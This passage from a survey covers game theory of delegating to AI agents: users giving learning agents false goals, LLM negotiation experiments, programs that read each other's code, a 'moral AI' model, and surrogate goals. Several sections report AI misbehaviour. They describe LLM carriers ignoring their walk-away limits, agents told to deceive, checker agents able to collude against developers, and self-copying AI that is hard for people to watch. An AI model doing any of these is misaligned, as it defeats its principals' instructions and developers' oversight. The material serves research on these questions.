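(the most it could have earned by playing one fixed action every round) − (what it actually earned),

where the first term takes the other agents' moves as they were. An agent that earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, when always playing Down would have earned 950, has a regret of 50, or 0.05 per round. A method minimises regret if this figure per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

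The agent acts on the goal its user declares and calculates its earnings from that goal. The user, however, cares about the average payoff measured by their true goal, which is their original preference. Before play begins, each user therefore chooses what goal to declare to their own agent, and these choices form a second game that Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game.

Low regret means that an agent has done well against the moves the other agents made. But the others were learning too, and would have moved differently if the agent had behaved differently. The agent cannot exploit this because it never tries to influence the others, but its user can by giving it a false goal.

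### When a lie pays

In some games, such as the one between Row and Column, repeatedly crossing out actions that are worse whatever the others do leaves a single equilibrium. When both users report their payoffs truthfully, their agents learn to play Down and Left, and Row's user gets 1. If Row's user instead tells the agent that Up is always better, Row's agent plays Up, Column's agent learns to play Right, and Row's user gets 3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in games of this kind, a user can gain by lying whenever moving first would get them more than the truthful equilibrium, provided they can misreport enough of their payoffs.

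A subtler lie earns Row's user even more. Suppose the user misreports only the payoff from Up and Left, claiming it is 100 instead of 0. Over many rounds, Row's agent then plays Up half the time and Column's agent plays Right 99% of the time. Row's user averages 3.47, because the agent often gets the 4 from Down and Right. Column's user gets 1 instead of 2.

Column's user can lie in return by claiming that Left is worth almost 2 when Row plays Up. This makes Column's agent harder to keep on Right, so Row's agent ends up playing Up nearly all the time. Row's user then gets nearly 3 and Column's user nearly 2. Kolumbus and Nisan's own example works the same way, and in it both users end up better off than if both had been honest.

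The second class of games is Cournot competition, where lying about costs has the same effect as a sales contract. One firm gains by understating its cost, but if two similar firms both do so, both earn less than if both had been honest.

If one firm has much lower costs, though, it can drive the other out by lying to its own agent about them. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and the firms' unit costs are 30 and 55. If both firms tell their agents the truth, the low-cost firm earns about 1,003 and its rival 44. If the low-cost firm tells its agent that units cost 10, the agent makes 45 units and the price falls from about 61.70 to 55. The rival can't make money at that price, so its agent learns to produce nothing, and the low-cost firm earns 1,125. Customers also gain from the lower price. In two-firm markets of this kind, honesty is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would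 produce nothing anyway or if both have zero costs.

### A lie that cancels out

In Kolumbus and Nisan's third class of games, the players' interests are opposed. In their example, a variant of matching pennies, Mia and Dev each show heads or tails. Mia wants the coins to match, and Dev wants them to differ. Mia's payoff is listed first.

| | Dev shows heads | Dev shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia shows heads** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
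| **Mia shows tails** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

With honest agents, Mia's shows heads two-thirds of the time and Dev's two-fifths. Mia averages 0.20 and Dev 0.33.

Now suppose Mia tells her agent that matching on heads is worth only 1. Dev's agent tends towards the mix that leaves Mia's agent nothing to gain from favouring either side. With the lower value, Dev's agent therefore moves towards showing heads half the time instead of two-fifths. Mia really values a match on heads at 2, so her average rises to 0.33. Dev can also lie, by telling his agent that his payoff of 3 is only 1.

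| | Dev is honest | Dev says 1 instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia is honest** | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| **Mia says 1 instead of 2** | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.50 |

Mia and Dev both do better when they tell these lies than when they are both honest. But each can then gain by changing their lie, and the only stable pair of claims is 3 for Mia and one-third for Dev. Mia then gets 0.20 and Dev 0.33, the same as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-by-two game of this type.

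### Why the false goal can stay secret

A secret sales contract fails because the rival can't respond to a contract it doesn't know about. In the quantity market, a learning agent told that units cost 25 when they actually cost 40 also does badly at first, making 27.5 units while the rival's agent makes 20.

But the rival's agent sees the firm make 27.5 units round after round and learns that its own 20 is too many, since the best reply to 27.5 is 16.25. As it cuts back, the firm's agent finds it worthwhile to make more, and the two move towards 30 and 15 units. The firm then earns 450, compared with 400 if both users were honest. The rival's agent never learns why the firm makes so much, but the firm doesn't need to disclose its agent's false goal, because repeated play reveals how much the firm makes and 15 is the best reply to 30 whatever the reason.

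The user is also less tempted to back out, because the rival's agent keeps learning. Once that agent has settled on 15 units, the user could earn more for a while by restoring the true cost, but both firms would then drift back to 20 units and a profit of 400 each.

### When repetition isn't enough

The firm loses about 56 a round until the rival's agent adjusts, and gains 50 a round afterwards. If the rival's agent adjusted all at once after 100 rounds, the firm would need another 113 rounds to come out ahead, so the lie would lose money in a market that lasted only 200 rounds.

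Kolumbus and Nisan's results hold in the limit as the number of rounds grows. When they simulated honest agents in the coin game for 50,000 rounds, the agents showed heads 66.5% and 40.5% of the time, close to the predicted 66.7% and 40%. In theory, gaps between the observed and predicted frequencies shrink with the square root of the number of rounds, so they would be about ten times as large after 500 rounds.

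The results also depend on the agents' average play settling down to something a user can predict. Kolumbus and Nisan show that in games with more than one coarse correlated equilibrium, two agents can both have low regret while their average play swings back and forth indefinitely. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no agent could do better on average by switching to one fixed action. A user would have to know which learning methods the agents use before choosing a false goal.

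A rival's user who expects the lie can make it less profitable. If one firm claims a cost of 25, its rival does best by declaring 28.75. The first firm then earns about 295, less than the 400 it would have earned if both had been honest. The rival earns 253, compared with the 225 it would get by declaring its true cost. If the rival instead replaces its learning agent with a program that always makes 20 units, the first firm's opening loss becomes permanent.

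### Lying to automated bidders

Whether users gain by lying to their agents can also depend on the rules of the auction. Kolumbus and Nisan study repeated auctions in a companion paper, *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021). In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them, but Kolumbus and Nisan find that users of learning agents gain by misreporting that value. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids and people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best to tell their agents the truth.

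An agent that keeps losing earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to bid its full value, and the winner pays less. When two users value the item equally, lying to their agents leaves them with 8/9 of its value between them and the auctioneer with the rest. The paper calls this implied collusion, although the users don't have to talk to each other.

Later work on advertising extends the problem from values to budgets. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) gives an example with two advertisers, whose budgets are 20 and 40, in which one does better by misreporting its budget to its own bidder. According to *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023), a first-price auction removes this incentive if each bidder applies the same multiplier to every item, but many other formats don't. That result assumes that advertisers can state their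 real goals. In the model in *Strategic Budget Selection*, advertisers want profit, but their bidders accept only a budget and a maximum bid, so even an honest advertiser has to give its bidder a goal that differs somewhat from its own.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of AI agents in general as a game between the people the agents serve. They show that the game's equilibria can harm everyone, as in the quantity market, and propose mediators to steer the agents towards better outcomes.

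### Telling a language model to be more or less patient

Language models can negotiate from written instructions, so a user can give one a false goal by writing a single sentence. The closest test of this is Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained as buyers and sellers over a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and a pair that hadn't agreed after ten rounds got nothing.

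Liang and Xu instructed each agent to bargain with a set level of patience, which they distinguished from the principal's real patience. At 0.9, a deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. They kept the other side at 0.9, told the agent 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and calculated what the principal would really have earned. They did this for 36 cases per side, which differed in the model, the level of demand and who made the first offer.

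| Principal's real patience | Side | Cases where the true setting was best | Average gain from the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 of 36 | 75 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 of 36 | 18 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 of 36 | 41 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 of 36 | 67 |

The most the two sides could earn together averaged about 1,560, so most of these gains are a few per cent of that total. They are also somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, a method that can never show a loss. Still, the setting clearly affected what principals earned.

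The best lie depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. When sellers' real patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more if told it was 0.9, as bargaining theory would suggest, since a patient bargainer can hold out. But when buyers' real patience was 0.9, five of the nine earned more on average if told it was lower. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 when told 0.7. Buyers told 0.7 agreed about 0.3 rounds sooner than those told 0.9, but that saves only about 3% of a deal's value. A principal would have to test the specific model instead of relying on theory.

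Unlike Kolumbus and Nisan, Liang and Xu told each agent how patient the other was. Each agent therefore took the other's patience setting as fact, even when it was false. They didn't test what happens when the settings are secret, or when both principals choose them strategically.

### Instructions the other side can't see

Other experiments kept the instructions private. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Another model then scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

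Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but did worse in them. Dominant agents got more out of each deal when the negotiation covered several issues, though they and their partners created less value together. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal, so these agents don't seem to have lost deals by being tough, as two stubborn bargainers do. But people chose their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may have differed in other ways, such as how well they explained the task. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting warmth and dominance directly and pairing every combination, which would avoid this problem.

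Aggressive instructions made less difference in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude models interviewed 69 employees and then traded their belongings for them, making 186 deals in the main run. Some employees asked for friendly bargaining, while one told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. After allowing for that, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices, the chance of a sale or what buyers paid. The choice of model mattered more. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less.

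None of these studies separates the effect of an instruction from the effect of the other side knowing about it. That would require giving agents the same instruction in two sets of negotiations and revealing it in only one. Comparing the studies gives a weak hint that disclosure matters. In Liang and Xu's experiment, where both sides knew the settings, buyers got 71% of the gains when they were much more patient than sellers and 40% when they were much less patient. Anthropic's hidden instructions had no detectable effect. But the difference could equally well be because a number in a payoff formula is a much more precise instruction than a request to bargain hard.

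Most of these negotiations were also single encounters. An agent could react to the other's offers within a conversation, but it didn't have thousands of rounds to learn that the other would never give way. A hidden false goal therefore had little chance to work as it does for Kolumbus and Nisan's agents.

### Agents that don't stay tough

Instructing an agent to be stubborn can work if the other agent gives in easily. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers instructed to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. General-purpose models made much smaller gains under this pressure, in some cases close to zero. A buyer trained to bargain still made a profit against all three sellers, and earned more than three times as much as the best general-purpose models against the insulting one. Such tactics may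 stop working as buyers improve.

The agent may also fail to follow its instructions. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compared language models playing freight carriers with simple programs that followed the same bargaining styles. The "hardliner" opened at 90% of the range above its costs, conceded little and was supposed to walk away in the eighth round. The tougher styles led to the longest negotiations and the fewest deals. But in one comparison of tough carriers, the language models reached a deal 63% of the time and the programs only 4.4%, apparently because the models sometimes did not follow their walk-away limits. The broker on the other side also saved more money against tough language models than against tough programs.

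Giving in saved many deals, so a carrier's owner might welcome it. But an owner who wants a firm limit would do better to enforce it with ordinary code that rejects any worse offer, even if the language model has accepted it.

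## AI agents whose rules the other side can read

A firm limit written in ordinary code can also work as a commitment, as long as the other side can read the code before acting. The agent's owner doesn't have to adopt a new preference or give the agent a false goal, because the other side responds to the rule it has read.

Economists first studied this with human delegates. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that delegation can lead to any Pareto optimal (efficient) outcome when everyone knows the contracts that players sign with their delegates. In the quantity market, one such outcome has each firm making 15 units and earning 450. The two owners who could choose only how to weight profit and revenue earned 288 each. Their loss therefore came partly from the narrow range of contracts available, not just from the contracts being visible.

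### Programs that read each other

Suppose two people each send a program to play this prisoner's dilemma once. The first player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both would normally defect and get 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each program can read the other's code first. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes his solution, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

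If both people submit this program, each copy cooperates with the other and both people get 3. If one person submits anything else, the other's copy defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

Unlike a player who visibly loves cooperating, the copying program can't be exploited, because it cooperates only with a program that will cooperate in return. But it doesn't guarantee a good result. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects.

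The copying program is also fragile. If one person renames a variable or adds a comment, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Strangers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it differently and get 1 each.

One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, each has to prove something about the other's proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this possible despite the circularity. If the programs can search through long enough proofs, they find the ones they need and cooperate. However, it may be impossible to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

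### Running the other program instead

Oesterheld's solution is for a program to simulate its opponent. Suppose a program cooperates immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but every step has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so it stops after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and the others cooperate too because each copies the result of its simulation.

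A program that always defects gets 5 from this opponent one time in twenty and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.20, less than the 3 it could have got by cooperating. Renaming a variable makes no difference, because the simulation depends only on what the program does. The method also works on a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the opponent can run it.

With three players, the simulations can multiply without limit. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the tenth level alone averages more than 600. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so the process has to end.

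Simulating every player matters when players have to know whom to punish. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 from one of them to the other. If both give, all three players get 6. If player 2 takes instead, player 2 gets 11. To bring this below 6, player 1 has to move 3 from player 2 to player 3, and player 3 has to switch to taking, which leaves player 2 with 5. But now players 2 and 3 are both taking, and player 1 has to know which of them started it. Cooper and colleagues' program can tell because it has access to a whole simulated history, while a program that simulates only one player, chosen at random, can't.

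With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can. Simulation still works in games like the three-player example, where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff.

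### When programs see only part of the code

Real agents will rarely see each other's full code. A company might, for example, let outsiders query its model without revealing the weights. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program gets only probabilities for which program it is facing. They prove that reading these probabilities doesn't change the possible outcomes in pure strategies if each player can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. Test results have this weakness if the agent can tell a test from a real interaction.

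They also simulated a prisoner's dilemma with a library of eight programs, varying how much of the uncertainty about the other program's identity a signal removed. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if there was at least an 80% chance, given the signal, that the other program was one it was designed to cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, every program defected in every equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50% instead of 80%, programs could cooperate once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty, while a threshold of 100% required the signal to identify the other program exactly.

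The jump is probably so sudden because all the programs in a simulation are equally cautious and therefore start cooperating at the same time. A mixed population might change more gradually, and other programs would have different thresholds.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation between AI agents. Developers sometimes use one agent to check another's work, and if the two can read each other well enough, they may be able to collude against the developer. The developer then has a reason to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

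### Can language models use what they read?

Reading a program helps only if the reader understands it. Suppose a reader cooperates whenever it judges the other program cooperative, and its judgment is right with probability *a*. Against this reader, a cooperative program gets 3*a* on average and a defecting one gets 5 − 4*a*. The cooperative program therefore does better if *a* is above five-sevenths, or about 71%.

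In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. At 88% accuracy, a cooperative program would get 2.64 in the example above and a defecting one would get 1.48. But these programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to deceive a reader.

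Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code. They told some agents only to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, simulated selection could favour either the honest or the deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

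Reading code may not have been what kept the agents cooperating. Each match of the prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, so a program could cooperate first and then copy its opponent's last move without reading its opponent's code. The agents' programs relied much less on reading code after the first match.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four dilemmas, including versions played only once. Without any help, nearly all the models defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In another version, players could let a mediator move for them, and everyone knew its full plan in advance. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both use it, and defect for a player who uses it alone. This has the same effect as the copying program, but the players don't have to write identical code.

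On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% without help, 70% with mediators, and 80% with contracts that let players pay each other for certain actions. Average payoffs rose to almost 100% under both arrangements when more successful models became more common in a simulated population. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use, so the test also measured how well they could design and choose rules. GPT-4o averaged only 24% with mediators, which suggests that weaker models may not benefit much from rules that others can read.

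Rules in plain language can work too. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a game in which one player reads the other's written strategy, then either splits 60 units evenly or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and applied them. Nine strategies played against one another and themselves in both roles. The winning strategy shared only with players who would share with it. The two strategies that ignored the other player's, "always share" and "always take", came eighth and ninth.

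Conditional sharing did well partly because the scoring gave smaller amounts more weight. Sharing added about five times as much to the recipient's score as it took from the giver's, so a strategy could share with five players and roughly break even if this persuaded one more to share with it. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies entered. Because the judge applied each document as written, no player could promise one thing and do another.

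### An AI that can only cooperate

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by Ao and Wu, considers a much simpler visible rule. People meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma above through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can do whatever its user wants. Each sees which AI the other has chosen before acting.

The moral AI removes the option to defect without changing anyone's preferences. A selfish person who used it would still want to defect but couldn't. That also makes it hard to use for mimicry, because anyone who chooses it to look trustworthy has to cooperate.

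Some people in the model are selfish and care only about the payoffs in the table. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Nobody can see which type another person is.

Without the moral AI, a conditional cooperator who expects the other person to cooperate with probability *p* gets 6*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if *p* is one half or more. Selfish people always defect, so nobody cooperates unless at least half the population are conditional cooperators.

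Suppose that a share *x* of people are conditional cooperators, and one of them chooses the moral AI while everyone else has the unconstrained one. Other conditional cooperators can see that this AI will cooperate, so they cooperate too, and the user gets 6 instead of 1. Selfish people defect, and the user gets 0 instead of 1. The moral AI is worth choosing if the expected gain, 5*x*, is greater than the expected loss, 1 − *x*, which is true when *x* is above one-sixth. So when *x* is between one-sixth and one-half, the moral AI brings about cooperation that wouldn't otherwise happen.

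Not all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI already cooperates with users of the moral AI and can still defect against everyone else. As more people adopt the moral AI, fewer conditional cooperators with unconstrained AIs remain whose cooperation a new user could gain. Adoption stops rising when conditional cooperators are equally happy with either AI.

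### Why the cooperative users become rarer

Selfish people benefit from the moral AI without using it, because they can defect against anyone who uses it and get a payoff of 5. The table shows average material payoffs for different shares of conditional cooperators, so it leaves out the extra 3 that conditional cooperators get from mutual cooperation.

| Conditional cooperators | Share of them using moral AI | A selfish person earns | A conditional cooperator earns |
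|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 2.12 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators as long as anyone uses the moral AI, so under the indirect evolutionary approach selfish people become more common. With fewer conditional cooperators, the moral AI becomes less attractive and fewer people use it. The process ends when conditional cooperators have fallen to one-sixth of the population and nobody uses the moral AI, at which point everyone defects and earns 1.

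Without the moral AI, a population with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, because everyone would have defected and earned the same. The moral AI raises both types' earnings at first, but the population ends up with fewer conditional cooperators, who were the people who wanted it.

The conditional cooperators gain from adopting moral AI when judged by their own preferences, which stay the same throughout. At a share of 40%, they get 2.4 on average, including the satisfaction of mutual cooperation, compared with 1 if there were no moral AI. But selection depends only on material payoff, and in those terms they fall behind.

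It is unclear how much this would matter in practice, because AI products change within months, while people's preferences probably change much more slowly and for many reasons besides what they earn through AI agents. The result also depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone. A version that defected against unconstrained AIs would be closer to Tennenholtz's copying program and would give selfish people nothing to exploit.

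### Visibility, loopholes and refusing to deal

The moral AI is less useful if people see another person's choice of AI only with probability *q*. A user who meets a conditional cooperator gets 6 if the other person sees the moral AI and 0 if not, so the first person to adopt it gets 6*qx* on average. Keeping the unconstrained AI gives 1, so adoption is worthwhile only if *x* is above 1/(6*q*).

| Chance that others see the choice of AI | Conditional cooperators needed for adoption |
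|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 41.7% |

This formula holds if *q* is above one-third. At lower values there may be other equilibria, which Ao and Wu leave for future work. Lower visibility makes the moral AI worse at producing cooperation, but it also stops the decline of conditional cooperators sooner. If they start at 40% of the population, their share falls to 16.7% when the choice of AI is always visible and to 33.3% when it is visible half the time. When it is visible only 40% of the time, nobody adopts the moral AI and the share stays at 40%.

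Rare loopholes have the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI's restriction fails one time in ten, and only its user knows when. Others still cooperate when they see the moral AI, because it will probably cooperate. The user gets nearly all the benefit of the commitment and can occasionally defect. The moral AI therefore remains attractive until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5%, instead of 16.7%, so that share declines a little further. A moral AI that failed very often would be useless as a commitment, and this result covers only failure rates below one-third.

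People might also refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI. In the model, both people then get a fixed amount less than 3. There can then be an equilibrium in which everyone, selfish or not, chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, so selfish people have no advantage and conditional cooperators don't become less common.

But refusal doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a refusal gives both sides 0.5 and conditional cooperators make up 10% of the population. In one equilibrium, they all use the moral AI and refuse to deal with the selfish people, who all use the unconstrained AI. The conditional cooperators earn 0.75 on average, because they refuse nine in ten of the people they meet. The selfish people earn 0.95, mostly by defecting against one another. Selection then favours selfishness, even though in the original model 10% is too few conditional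 cooperators for anyone to adopt the moral AI.

Visibility plays a different role in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unpublished paper by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. As Ao and Wu describe it, the paper is about AI in machines that copy themselves. An AI that promotes its own copying can spread at the expense of useful production, and this danger is greater when people can't fully see what the AI is doing. Transparency therefore helps people control a badly behaved AI. In Ao and Wu's model, by contrast, the AI does exactly what it is supposed to do, and greater transparency lets selfish people exploit more of its users.

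### What AI agents disclose about themselves

The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, already requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing details such as its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. As Ao and Wu note, the card doesn't certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. The other side may learn who provides the agent and what it can do, but not whether it can break an agreement.

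Knowing an agent's provider might still help the other side predict some of its behaviour. OpenAI's model specification includes rules that neither developers nor users can override, and Anthropic's constitution has hard constraints. But both companies also let customers adjust much of a model's other behaviour. Someone negotiating with an agent would usually want to know its user's private instructions, such as whether to hold out for a better price, and knowing the provider doesn't reveal these.

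Even without a card, the other side can sometimes guess which model it is dealing with from the model's writing style. The chance of recognition would therefore be above zero, though probably well short of certainty, and a user could lower it by asking the agent to write differently.

Adding a promise to cooperate to the card wouldn't solve the problem, since an unconstrained agent could publish the same promise. The other side would need evidence that the agent, given its user's instructions, can't defect. Reading the code may be enough for a simple program that releases a payment only when the goods arrive, but getting such evidence for a language model involves the same difficulties as verifying an AI's goals.

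## Surrogate goals that draw threats away

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that threats will target something the principal doesn't care about. It isn't meant to deter attackers, as a reputation for revenge is, or to make the other side give in, as stubborn bargaining is. Others can still threaten the agent, and it may still give in, but if it refuses and they carry out the threat, the principal isn't hurt.

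Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the name in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). His example is an agent who fears death threats and so comes to care intensely about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of making a death threat.

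Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a more ordinary example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A rival tells the agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. But Bob has made his agent care just as much about the rival burning $100 as about the adverts. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work.

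Suppose the market is worth 80 to each of them, and the adverts would do 200 worth of damage to Bob.

| | Bob's original preferences | The agent's adopted preferences | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| **Agent refuses, rival runs the adverts** | −200 | −200 | −100 |
| **Agent refuses, rival burns $100** | 0 | −200 | −100 |

If the agent yields 70% of the time and the rival carries out every threat that fails, Bob loses an average of 116 when the rival threatens adverts and 56 when the rival threatens to burn money. The rival gains an average of 26 in both cases.

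Once the rival has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like his agent to refuse, because the fire wouldn't hurt him. But if she expected a refusal, she would go back to threatening to run adverts. The agent therefore has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one.

These preferences give the rival no reason to favour either threat, so she might still choose adverts. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to yield to advert threats. But the agent would then also be less willing to yield to rivals who have never heard of its surrogate goal, and some of them would run the adverts as a result.

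### What happens if nobody notices

Most of the preference changes discussed earlier did harm when others failed to notice them. A surrogate goal mostly avoids this problem. As Baumann points out, a threatener who doesn't believe in the new goal will threaten the old one, and the agent will respond as it would have before.

If the rival knows about the surrogate goal with probability *p*, and threatens to burn money whenever she knows, Bob loses 116 − 60*p* per threat on average. The surrogate goal therefore helps him if there is any chance that she knows about it, whereas revenge and stubbornness help only if others recognise them often enough.

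This assumes that the surrogate goal affects the agent only when someone makes a threat. An agent that hated all burning of money might spend Bob's savings protecting strangers' banknotes from fire. If only one decision in a hundred involves a threat, the surrogate goal saves Bob at most 0.6 per decision on average, and even small side effects could cancel that out.

Baumann suggests choosing something that almost never occurs by itself, such as the platinum sphere. The agent could also care about it only when someone uses it as a threat, but this requires distinguishing threats from ordinary offers, which is difficult. In a bolder version, the agent tries to prevent something that its principal would like. Bob's agent might dread the rival giving $100 to Bob's favourite charity, so if the threat failed and the rival carried it out, Bob would benefit. Baumann considers this version particularly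 brittle.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer developed a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021; journal version 2022). A safe Pareto improvement is a change in agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done, so the principals don't need to predict how their agents will bargain.

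In the main example, two countries want the same desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can raise an army or not. A country without an army loses 5 if the other has one, so both raise armies. Their payoffs are then as follows.

| | Other country demands | Other country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that if both made demands, each would get 1 instead of going to war.

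Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. Suppose both parliaments tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1, and every other result stays the same.

If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the equilibrium where both behave alike, the new instructions raise the average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would never have clashed, the outcome stays the same. The parliaments can agree to the instructions without knowing which case applies.

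Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament's instructions match, like the programs that cooperate with their own copies. Without this condition, one country could gain by sending its army against an unarmed neighbour.

The argument assumes that agents never choose an action that is worse for them than another whatever the others do, and that removing such actions doesn't affect their other choices. This could fail if the agents can make further commitments of their own. The argument also assumes that agents play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. People might not, since a commissioner who knows that no soldiers will die may demand the desert more boldly, even if a clash would reduce the commissioner's pay as much as a war would. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context can affect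 how people play, but leave this out of their model.

### Changing one agent or both

Bob changes only his own agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such one-sided changes can be safe for both principals, using an example in which two robots share a resource and each choose between two projects. The first robot always has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal and adjusts its goals so that it values each combination of projects as it did before. The second robot then stops guarding. The robots should still choose the same projects as they would have otherwise, and both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose.

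When several safe improvements are available, the principals may disagree about which to adopt. In the desert example, another arrangement might give the first country the whole desert when unarmed demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can avoid this dispute by accepting whichever safe improvement the other side asks for, since that improvement will usually be better than war.

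In some games, changing instructions isn't enough. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the principals pay each other. In its example, two players can each dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving always gives them more.

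The players agree to first write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar arrangements for the other results, every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The game keeps its strategic structure, and no player ends up with less. In randomly generated games, safe improvements were substantially more common and larger with payments than with earlier methods.

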